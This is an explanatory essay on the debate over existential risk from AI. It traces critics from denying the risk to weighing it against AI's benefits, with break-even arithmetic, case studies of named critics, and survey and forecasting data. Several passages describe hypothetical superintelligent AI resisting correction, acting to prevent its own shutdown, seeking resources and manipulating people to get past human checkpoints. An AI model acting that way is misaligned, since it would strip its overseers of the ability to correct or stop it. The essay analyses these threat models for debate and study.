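# Weighing AI risk against its benefits: what critics take on when they stop denying the risk

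## From denying the danger to weighing it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems bring about an existential catastrophe. The term covers human extinction, as well as outcomes that people survive but in which humanity permanently loses its prospects or its control over its own future. Nick Bostrom (2009), a philosopher whose work started much of this debate, wrote that such an event would "completely and irreversibly destroy humanity's future". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The wider sense is safer for weighing the risk against AI's benefits, since people who survive under machines they cannot overrule have still lost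 a great deal.

Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do. Whatever its goal, the machine will probably have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. If it can also improve its own design, it may quickly become more capable than its makers, and it may be able to resist correction by the time they notice that its goal is wrong. Accidents and misuse of AI (to make biological weapons, for instance) could also lead to disaster, but most of the early argument was about machines that their makers can't control.

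Critics have answered with two kinds of argument. A denial argument claims that catastrophic AI risk is absent or too small to count. A weighing argument grants some risk but claims that the benefits of AI, or the downsides of precaution, are larger. The older criticism is mostly denial. As late as 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the great minds of the day had put their effort into "various forms of denial" instead of weighing risks and benefits.

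### The denial arguments before 2015

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the sceptics' objections into six categories in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). Four arguments directly concern how likely a catastrophe is, and critics had published all four before 2015.

One argument for denying the danger was that machines will not become intelligent enough to pose it. In November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said in *The Myth Of AI* that the biggest threat from AI is probably the one "due to AI not actually existing". He argued that programs that looked intelligent, such as automatic translators, worked by recombining examples from millions of human translators, and that talk of a superior new being added a kind of religion to ordinary engineering. This was a fair description of translation software in 2014, but it is a weak reason to think that no later machine could outthink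 people. Lanier allowed as much when he said that no algorithm was good enough to run a killer drone "for the time being". Russell replied to the stronger claim, that such machines are impossible, by asking what evidence could ever show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain.

Others thought the danger real in principle but too far off to matter. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He pointed out that a Roomba does not know that humans exist, and that engineers needed a century after the first aeroplanes to make one that could land on a branch. He also cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else. But that finding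 weakens his case. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, objected that if nobody knows when such AI will come, nobody should be confident that it is centuries away. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, quotes the exchange. Even a distant date would not be a reason to wait. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, Russell wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

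A third argument was that intelligence does not bring hostile aims. The philosopher John Searle made it in October 2014, in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so they cannot want to kill anyone. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes this sentence and replies to it. Arthur Samuel of IBM had made a similar argument in *Science* in September 1960, writing that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are its programmer's (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

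The problem with this argument is that the feared scenario does not require a machine to have a will or any malice. Norbert Wiener gave an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a few months before Samuel wrote: a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner by making unsalable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped. Searle may well be right about consciousness, but MIRI made the same reply to him, that the danger lies in skilled planning towards a badly chosen goal, whether or not the machine is conscious.

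Finally, there was the off switch. Alan Turing had mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as early as 1951, according to Wilks (2019), but took little comfort from it. Ernest Davis (2014) was more confident. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, he wrote that because people build the machines, a switch that a machine cannot block is "very easily done". He proposed a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade on a signal. Wiener had already raised a problem with this half a century earlier. He wrote that if a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Russell added that a superintelligent machine would foresee the switch and act to prevent its use, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

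Davis does not fit the label of denier very well. In the same review, Davis grants that general AI is potentially dangerous and says that rules halting research far short of human intelligence would not be objectionable. Plenty of people hold mixed views like this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 42% of whom agreed that AGI (there, AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn them off. Yet 77% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42% and 77% add up to more than 100%, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that AGI is too remote to worry about and that researchers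 should worry. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But some experts clearly still accepted the old arguments, alongside views that are hard to reconcile with them.

### What Bostrom and the critics disagreed about in 2003

An exchange in the journal *Futures* shows what the argument was like before anyone did much weighing of risks against benefits. Bostrom (2000) argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that human-level machine intelligence might well appear within half a century. The journal ran the paper in 2003 with responses from five commentators, and Bostrom replied that year in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He defended three claims: that there is a substantial probability of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, that this would have immense consequences, and that people should therefore pay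 it serious attention.

Ellen Jenkins accepted Bostrom's claim about the consequences but rejected his forecast, arguing that he had mistaken progress on AI's modest everyday goals for progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. Bostrom replied that the forecast had never depended on what most researchers were currently trying to build. Steve Fuller accepted the forecast but doubted the consequences. He thought that history depends on knowledge that large numbers of reasonably well-off people can use, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect superhuman computers to reach them. Bostrom answered that AI programs cost very little to copy, and that even a few could change a great deal through their inventions.

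Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone familiar with the failures of large IT systems would soon lose their "fantasies" about ever-smarter machines, because bigger software has more bugs. Bostrom partly agreed about the classical approach to AI, in which programs break when anything is slightly wrong, but not about machines modelled on the brain, which works reliably although its components are unreliable. Graham Molitor seemed to accept everything.

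Most of the dispute was about whether the machines would come and whether they would matter. Only Rakesh Kapoor asked whether anyone should want them, and whether AI would help the 1.2 billion people then living on less than a dollar a day or do anything about war or climate change. Bostrom thought this set an absurdly high bar for a new technology, since even slight help with one of these problems could be hugely valuable. In a parenthesis, Bostrom also put the questions in an order that later writers would need. Even if machine intelligence raised the overall risk to humanity, which Bostrom considered far from obvious because it might also reduce other risks, one would still have to weigh the added risk against the benefits. If the risks came out larger, one would then have to ask whether trying to slow the technology down would reduce them, which was also "very far from obvious". Bostrom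 put no numbers on any of this in the reply, and in 2003 hardly needed to, because most of the critics were still arguing about the forecast.

### The basic comparison

Weighing the risk in numbers takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose people can either go ahead with advanced AI now or wait first. Waiting could mean a pause, which halts frontier AI development or deployment for a set or open period, or pacing, which limits how fast frontier AI advances without fully halting it. Going ahead now carries some probability of catastrophe, and going ahead after the wait carries another, perhaps lower. The risk reduction from delay is the first probability minus the second. It measures how much waiting lowers the probability, not how high the probability was to begin with.

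Against this stands the cost of delay: the benefits lost because advanced AI arrives later, including deaths it would have prevented. Waiting is better when

(risk reduction from delay) × (loss in a catastrophe) > cost of delay.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, that is, the size of the loss multiplied by the change in its probability. The right side is the price. (The formula is a little crude, because it charges the full price even in cases where the catastrophe happens anyway and there were no benefits to lose.)

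Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 arbitrary units of value and a delay would lose 5. If the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, it saves an expected 1% of 1,000, or 10 units, so people should wait. If it lowers the risk only to 9.8%, it saves an expected 2 units, so waiting is a mistake. In both cases, people who go ahead at once face a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is appallingly high. Waiting is wrong in the second case because it reduces that risk too little to make up for the loss from delay.

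This holds at almost any starting level of risk. A fall from 50% to 49.8% also yields a gain of 2, so even a 50% chance of disaster would not justify that particular delay, though it might strongly justify looking for a better one. A fall from 1% to 0.3% yields a gain of 7, which is enough to justify the delay. But with these stakes, if the risk starts below 0.5%, even removing all of it would gain less than the 5 lost by delaying.

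That floor is one instance of a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. The break-even risk depends on how much the delay reduces the danger. If the delay eliminates the danger, break-even is 0.5%. If it removes a tenth of the danger, break-even rises to 5%, and if it removes only a fiftieth, to 25%. Two people who agree about the stakes and put the present risk at, say, 10% could still disagree about waiting because only one of them expects safety research to make much progress in that time.

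### What each kind of argument has to supply

Someone who denies the risk can skip all of this. If the probability of catastrophe is zero, waiting cannot lower it, so the left side of the comparison is zero and any delay with a downside is a waste. This holds however bad a catastrophe would be and however large the benefits are. Any one of the four old arguments would end the discussion if it worked completely. Pinker (2015) could therefore combine versions of all four in a short essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, without saying how much each one contributed.

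Whether a risk is "too small to count" depends on what it is compared with. In the example, a 0.4% risk is too small, because removing all of it would save 4 units but lose 5. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, removing the same risk would save 4,000. People's estimates of the loss do differ by factors like that, largely because they disagree about whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist anyway, count. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the loss from extinction also includes all later generations. A critic who says the risk is tiny, rather than nil, has already started weighing it, even without stating the numbers.

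A weighing argument needs estimates of the risk now, the risk after waiting, the loss and the cost of delay. In an early example, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) granted that the threat is not zero but held that fear of "very improbable negative outcomes" should not delay the benefits of AI. He also argued that waiting would not help, because the means of controlling AI will come from progress in AI, so a delay postpones the solution along with the problem. This implies that the risk reduction from delay is close to zero, and it is the more interesting half of his case because it would hold even if the risk were large. But Agar put no figure on the risk, the benefits or the effect of waiting, so a reader cannot tell whether a "very improbable" risk is above or below the break-even point. Ten years later, Bostrom (2026) modeled the trade-off in *Optimal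 Timing for Superintelligence* and concluded that for people now alive, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

Irreversibility and option value also affect how people use the comparison. An outcome is irreversible if people could not undo it later, even with all the resources available to them. Extinction is the clearest example. When people could reverse only one of two choices, that choice may have option value, which is the extra value of being able to act on what they learn later.

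The other idea is the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence. If the side with the burden fails to do so, the other side's position stands. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. Critics who denied the risk could leave the burden with those raising the alarm, since there seemed to be no reason to wait without evidence of danger. Critics who grant the risk and still want to go ahead make their own claims about how much good AI will do and how little a delay would help, and those claims need evidence too.

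## Establishing what a critic has conceded

A critic who says "of course there is some risk" could mean that a catastrophe is barely conceivable, or that it is likely enough to justify slowing AI down, and people on both sides tend to hear whichever suits them. It helps to establish whether the critic accepts each of four claims: that an existential catastrophe from AI is possible, that it is probable enough to be worth acting on, that nobody could undo it, and that action now could make it less likely.

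### What each answer commits a critic to

A critic who grants that a catastrophe is possible concedes very little. They can no longer dismiss the risk by saying its probability is zero, but they can still say that the chance is one in a billion. They then need to give a reason for thinking it so small.

*Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. With about 8 billion people alive, someone who accepts a 1% chance of extinction has accepted an expected loss of 80 million lives, before counting any future generations, which is hard to call negligible. The critic can still reply that other dangers are larger, or that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. But a critic who only calls the risk "remote" or "speculative" hasn't really answered whether it is worth acting on.

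Extinction is obviously irreversible, but many people who grant that AI could do terrible harm are picturing harm that society would notice and repair. They can still rely on fixing things as they break. Someone who grants that the harm would be permanent can't rely on that for the final failure, though they can still argue that smaller failures will come first and give warning.

The question about action has to specify which action, such as safety research, rules for AI companies, pacing or a pause. A person can think that research helps a lot while a pause achieves nothing. A critic could also answer yes to every question, agree that a pause would make a permanent catastrophe less likely, and still oppose it because the losses from delay would be greater. This would be a pure weighing argument. None of the critics below makes it in full, because each stops agreeing at an earlier question.

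### Goertzel in 2010

Ben Goertzel, who was building a general-purpose AI system called OpenCog, made an early concession in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had helped fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had held the title of director of research there. Then people influenced by the institute began telling him that building AGI (artificial general intelligence) without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built AGI without such a proof would very probably end the human race.

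Goertzel could not find the argument for this set out anywhere, so he assembled one from four claims. The first was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second was that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. The third was that an AGI would probably improve itself very fast once it reached a certain level, which the institute's circle called a hard takeoff. The fourth was that a hard takeoff from an AGI without proven safety would probably produce something with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest.

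Goertzel granted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, and extinction is permanent. He did not grant that this was likely. He wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. This is a good answer to people who say that disaster is nearly certain, but it does not show that the probability is low. He also wrote that he did not know how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence, and if nobody can estimate those odds, they might be high.

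He wanted researchers to build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity would then know far more when deciding whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. But he thought holding back now would be an extremely bad idea, because AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other new technologies, and because nobody was going to halt the race voluntarily anyway. If his opponents compared AGI builders to mass murderers, he could reply that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI are "killing my grandma".

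An argument that weighs AI's risks against its benefits, and measures the harm of delay in lives, was in print by 2010. It has a weakness that recurs in later versions. Goertzel's plan works only if early AGIs stay weak long enough for people to learn from them. He expected fairly gradual progress, but if he was wrong, the experiment people were supposed to learn from could itself cause the catastrophe.

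Goertzel's position seems to have been stable. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, began with points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree. One was that humans are on a risky course in general, as Goertzel had already written in the 2010 essay.

### Cowen and Andreessen in 2023

The economist Tyler Cowen conceded much less in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine". He argued that nobody foresaw where printing or fossil fuels would lead when they were new, so the right response to any specific forecast about AI is "radical agnosticism". He also denied that people could keep things as they were, because the long period of American dominance and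 slow technological change was ending anyway. He thought China would build AI if America waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He therefore concluded that America should "take the plunge".

Cowen grants that catastrophe is possible but avoids saying whether it is probable enough to act on. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked him whether "distant possibility" meant 33% (Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction), 5 to 10%, or 1%. Alexander also disputed the idea that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. In his example, astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which involves killing everybody, would not make the danger 1%, because the items may not be equally likely.

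This objection leaves Cowen without an argument for a low probability. But Alexander goes too far when he adds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Three mutually exclusive statements can't each be 50% likely, so the probability someone assigns depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Alexander found the same fault in counting scenarios.

Cowen's agnosticism is also hard to reconcile with his forecast, in the same post, that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. His argument against waiting is stronger. If China would go ahead regardless, an American halt might barely reduce the risk, whether that risk were 1% or 30%. But this argument needs evidence about what China would do and what diplomacy could achieve, and Cowen offers little beyond the failures of other international bodies.

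His other statements fit this one. In a December 2022 talk, which New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023) quotes, he treated the spread of the worry as an interesting historical and sociological question. In a November 2023 column, Cowen (2023) reported that AI pessimists almost never say they have changed their investments to match their beliefs, though he added that people should keep encouraging safety work. The point about investments has some force against someone who expects near-certain doom, but little against someone who puts the risk at 5% and will still need their savings in the other 95% of cases. Cowen also told an interviewer, as quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. He has funded some alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the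 goals people intend, so he does think some action helps, but he has not granted that delay would help.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is often grouped with Cowen, but he conceded less. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that he wrote the essay in answer to a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. He appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast the same month. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct the arguments of that podcast's guests. In their reconstruction, Andreessen denies the risk, arguing that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. He argues there that the claims make no testable predictions and contradict themselves, because they describe a machine that is clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

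Four months later, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Goertzel's remark about his grandmother was nearly the same, but he had first granted that AGI might kill everyone, and Andreessen had not. A claim about the harm done by delay therefore does not show that the speaker has conceded anything.

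### Risks that critics call small, distant or manageable

A few critics have been more exact. In November 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* that the chance of catastrophe is about 1%, which they called a tail risk worth considering but not the dominant risk in the world. Their main reason was that developers can inspect and alter every part of an AI's network and train it directly towards the behaviour they want, which nobody can do with a human brain. This reasoning can be doubted, since developers can see every number in a network without understanding it, but the estimate lets us compare the risk with what a delay would lose. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe destroys 1,000 units and a delay loses 5, a 1% risk would justify waiting if the delay removed more than half of it. Belrose and Pope could reply that control is already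 going well, so a delay would remove much less of the risk.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers granted that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" but thought it extremely unlikely, without giving a number. They were responding in Noema magazine to a statement of May 30, 2023, in which prominent experts called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The four researchers denied that this risk belongs beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

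Their most interesting argument is about what they call checkpoints. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would cut off its own supplies. That would change only if machines ran the entire supply chain, from mining and shipping to chip factories and power stations. People would see such an economy coming and could intervene at each major step. They could likewise foresee and prevent AI being given control of weapons of mass destruction. If this is right, there is little to gain from acting early, because better-informed people can act later.

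The argument depends on people being both able to see a checkpoint and willing to stop at it. Each step towards an automated economy would probably make somebody money, and none of them has to look like the dangerous one. Richards and colleagues also raise the possibility that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building what it needs. They propose investing in AI literacy and in tools against manipulation, as people now do against phishing. These measures may work against present-day scams, but they are much less reassuring against a superintelligence.

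They add that worrying about AI extinction resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the unlikely danger outweighs everything else. This is a fair objection to calculations with infinities, but the case for precaution does not need an infinite loss, because a 1% chance of a large finite loss is worth weighing.

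In Russell's example, an asteroid is certain to hit in 2069, so nobody would wait to act. Richards and colleagues point out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids in general, because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Both positions are sensible for the asteroid described, so the disagreement is over which one AI resembles, and the comparison can't settle that. Richards and colleagues do identify a drawback of precaution besides delay, since it would lead regulators and academics to shift attention and funding away from surveillance, manipulation and other present harms. They still want some research on extinction risks to continue.

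Other critics argue that the danger is distant rather than small. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher in 2024, calls the risk "absolutely real" but far enough off that work on both capabilities and safety should simply continue. A commenter asked whether the "foreseeable future" meant 3 years, 10, 30, 100 or 1,000. The claim lacks a date, just as Cowen's "distant possibility" lacks a probability. It also repeats the old argument that the danger is too far off to matter, but phrases it as a concession.

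In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conceded less than their moderate tone might suggest. They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals diverge disastrously from what people want, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They therefore did not concede even that it is possible, and they distrust attempts to put a probability on it. They did recommend building resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, in preference to restricting who can build powerful AI. Resilience helps against many dangers at once, but recovery requires that people survive and remain in control. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be permanent will therefore find that the proposal leaves out the case that worries them most.

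The paired statements give little sign that anyone changed their mind. Goertzel was already weighing the risk against the benefits in 2010, Cowen's concession remained slight, and Andreessen moved from denying the danger to stressing the harm of delay without first conceding that the danger was real. The other concessions came from people who had not made the denial arguments described earlier. On this evidence, the debate changed more because new people joined it than because old sceptics changed their views.

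### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In a paper revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues examined a much larger set of speakers, the guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They had language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks in 493 episodes of long interviews (two were unavailable), then break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

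This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs. The researchers dropped 40 in which both conclusions came from the same speaker, leaving 9,182. The models classified each pair by whether one person could hold both conclusions, and for 7,526 pairs (82%) the answer was no.

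The models then looked for conflicting premises and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled something else. They sorted the roots by type. Causal disagreements are about how one thing leads to another, forecast disagreements are about what will happen, and evaluative disagreements are about what is good or bad. The table compares each type's average share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the arguments.

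| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The guests stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them. About two-thirds of the roots of their disagreements concerned mechanisms and predictions. Values played a small part, which suggests that these optimists and pessimists mostly did not disagree about, say, how much future generations matter. They were still arguing about whether the catastrophe would happen. The optimists also used versions of arguments that critics had published before 2015. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, five argued that designed machines lack the evolved drives that would make them a threat, and four relied on human oversight and shutdown.

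One comparison pairs the AI researcher Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy. In the models' reconstruction, LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable and that people overstate them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can begin with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, as they refined jet engines over decades. He also expects many groups to build AI at once, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more while modifying itself, and that an existential failure would leave no second chance.

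The models found seven clashes between the two men and traced them to three disagreements. The first is whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is whether good AIs could contain rogue ones, so that failures remain recoverable. The third is whether people, who have historically developed countermeasures to new technologies, can do the same for dangers that allow no second chance. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Of the four questions, they mostly dispute whether people could undo the damage and whether careful engineering along the way would prevent it.

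LeCun and Yampolskiy may each be right about different failures. The early ones could be recoverable, as LeCun expects, and a later one final, as Yampolskiy fears. The outcome would then depend on whether people learn enough from the early failures before the final one happens. Yampolskiy also argues that permanent safety cannot be guaranteed, but LeCun can think the risk is low without such a guarantee. Yampolskiy's pessimism also weakens the case for a temporary pause, because if control is unsolvable, a few more years of research will not solve it and a pause only postpones the danger.

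The percentages call for some caution. Fridman chose the guests for his podcast, so they are not a representative sample of experts or critics. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a single argument can count about a hundred times. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error and still found an excess of causal and forecast disagreements. The models also had to supply premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of the evaluative premises, so the share for values is probably the least reliable number in the table.

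Humans checked only the first part of the work. Two doctoral students read 200 reconstructed arguments from 30 summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. The later steps, which produced the percentages, were checked only by comparing models. Both DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict about 74% of the time, and both matched the final sorting into roots and consequences about 73% of the time. That is enough agreement to trust the broad ranking, but not to distinguish a causal share of 40% from one of 36%. An earlier project cited in the paper offers some support. Opposing experts in that project argued for months and also ended up divided more over forecasts and mechanisms than over morals.

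### The misreading of Bostrom in 2023

People also overstate concessions from the other side. In November 2023, Bostrom gave an interview to the online magazine UnHerd, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the disputed part in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. Bostrom said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, because every path to a really great future leads through it. He had begun to worry slightly that growing alarm would go too far and lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds it. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year before. When asked whether he regretted focusing on risk, he said yes, and explained that the problem now had attention after decades of neglect, so there was less need to add to the concern.

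Jordan Chase-Young posted the passage online, announcing that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk" and now feared that a frightened herd would crush AI. Cowen linked to the post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist", a reference to the investor Peter Thiel's name for Bostrom. The regret was real, and Chase-Young included a long transcript, but in it Bostrom also said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that concern about it should be slightly higher than it was. By Mowshowitz's count, about the first 80% of the interview was about the dangers.

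Bostrom had not withdrawn any of his answers to the four questions. He still thought a catastrophe was possible, likely enough to need more attention, permanent, and avoidable with care. He added that never building AI would also be a terrible loss. That is a reason not to give up AI for good, but it has very little bearing on whether to wait five years or even fifty. Other people who worry about AI had already made the same point. In June 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI had written that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be the worst catastrophe in history.

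Mowshowitz agreed that never building AI would be tragic, but he would still choose that over the risk he saw in going ahead. He said he would accept some chance of extinction to avoid a permanent ban, more than 2% but far less than 50%. This is in effect his break-even risk for never building AI. His figure for a short delay could be much lower, since a short delay gives up far less. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs delay itself and grants the critics much more of what they wanted, but he had not done so in 2023.

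## Putting a probability on catastrophe

A limit such as Mowshowitz's is useful only alongside an estimate of the risk, and published estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions. A probability of catastrophe is ambiguous unless its author specifies the event, the date by which it would happen, and any assumptions, such as whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether safety work continues.

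### How one set of beliefs gives 2% or 20%

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence before 2050 and a 90% chance that someone builds it eventually. She thinks that, whenever it arrives, there is a 20% chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future if safety work continues, and a 40% chance if that work stops. If humanity loses control, she thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone dies. For simplicity, assume that any disaster happens soon after superintelligence arrives and that there is no danger without it.

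| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction before 2050? | 2% |
| Will humanity permanently lose control to AI before 2050? | 10% |
| Will humanity ever permanently lose control to AI? | 18% |
| Will it do so if someone builds superintelligence? | 20% |
| Will it do so if someone builds superintelligence and safety work stops? | 40% |

A newspaper could call her a 2% optimist or a 20% pessimist and quote her accurately both times.

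Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent training AI on human feedback, published several such estimates in April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the 46%, in a list that opens with a figure for extinction, though it notes that definitions of "doom" vary. The range above comes from the same list, which has Yann LeCun below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

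### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked about half of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

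Other respondents got slightly different questions. When the question set a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%. When it asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. This narrower question should not have produced higher estimates, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Mentioning control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Since a few words can double the median, the difference between 5% and 10% is too small to rely on.

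Some participants disliked the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he regretted taking part because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. He is right that such answers are not a risk analysis, but they are still decent evidence that worry about extinction was common in the field.

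The survey is also old. AI Impacts, which ran it, did another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Anyone who says in 2026 that AI researchers put the risk at 5% is therefore usually describing what those researchers thought in 2023.

Newer polls have put similar questions to more unusual samples. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who choose to attend an event on AI extinction are unlikely to be typical, and the organisers had changed the wording to ask about "unimpeded" AI development. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each. The models' answer of about 10% adds little to the human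 surveys, because the models learned from human writing, which includes those surveys and the arguments about them.

### The 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes it in a post written with the institute. The 169 participants were roughly half subject experts and half superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their forecasts. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, the institute rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting each other's forecasts.

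*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate in which they could earn money by persuading others.

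For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is about 170 times the second, and wording can't explain the gap because both groups answered the same question.

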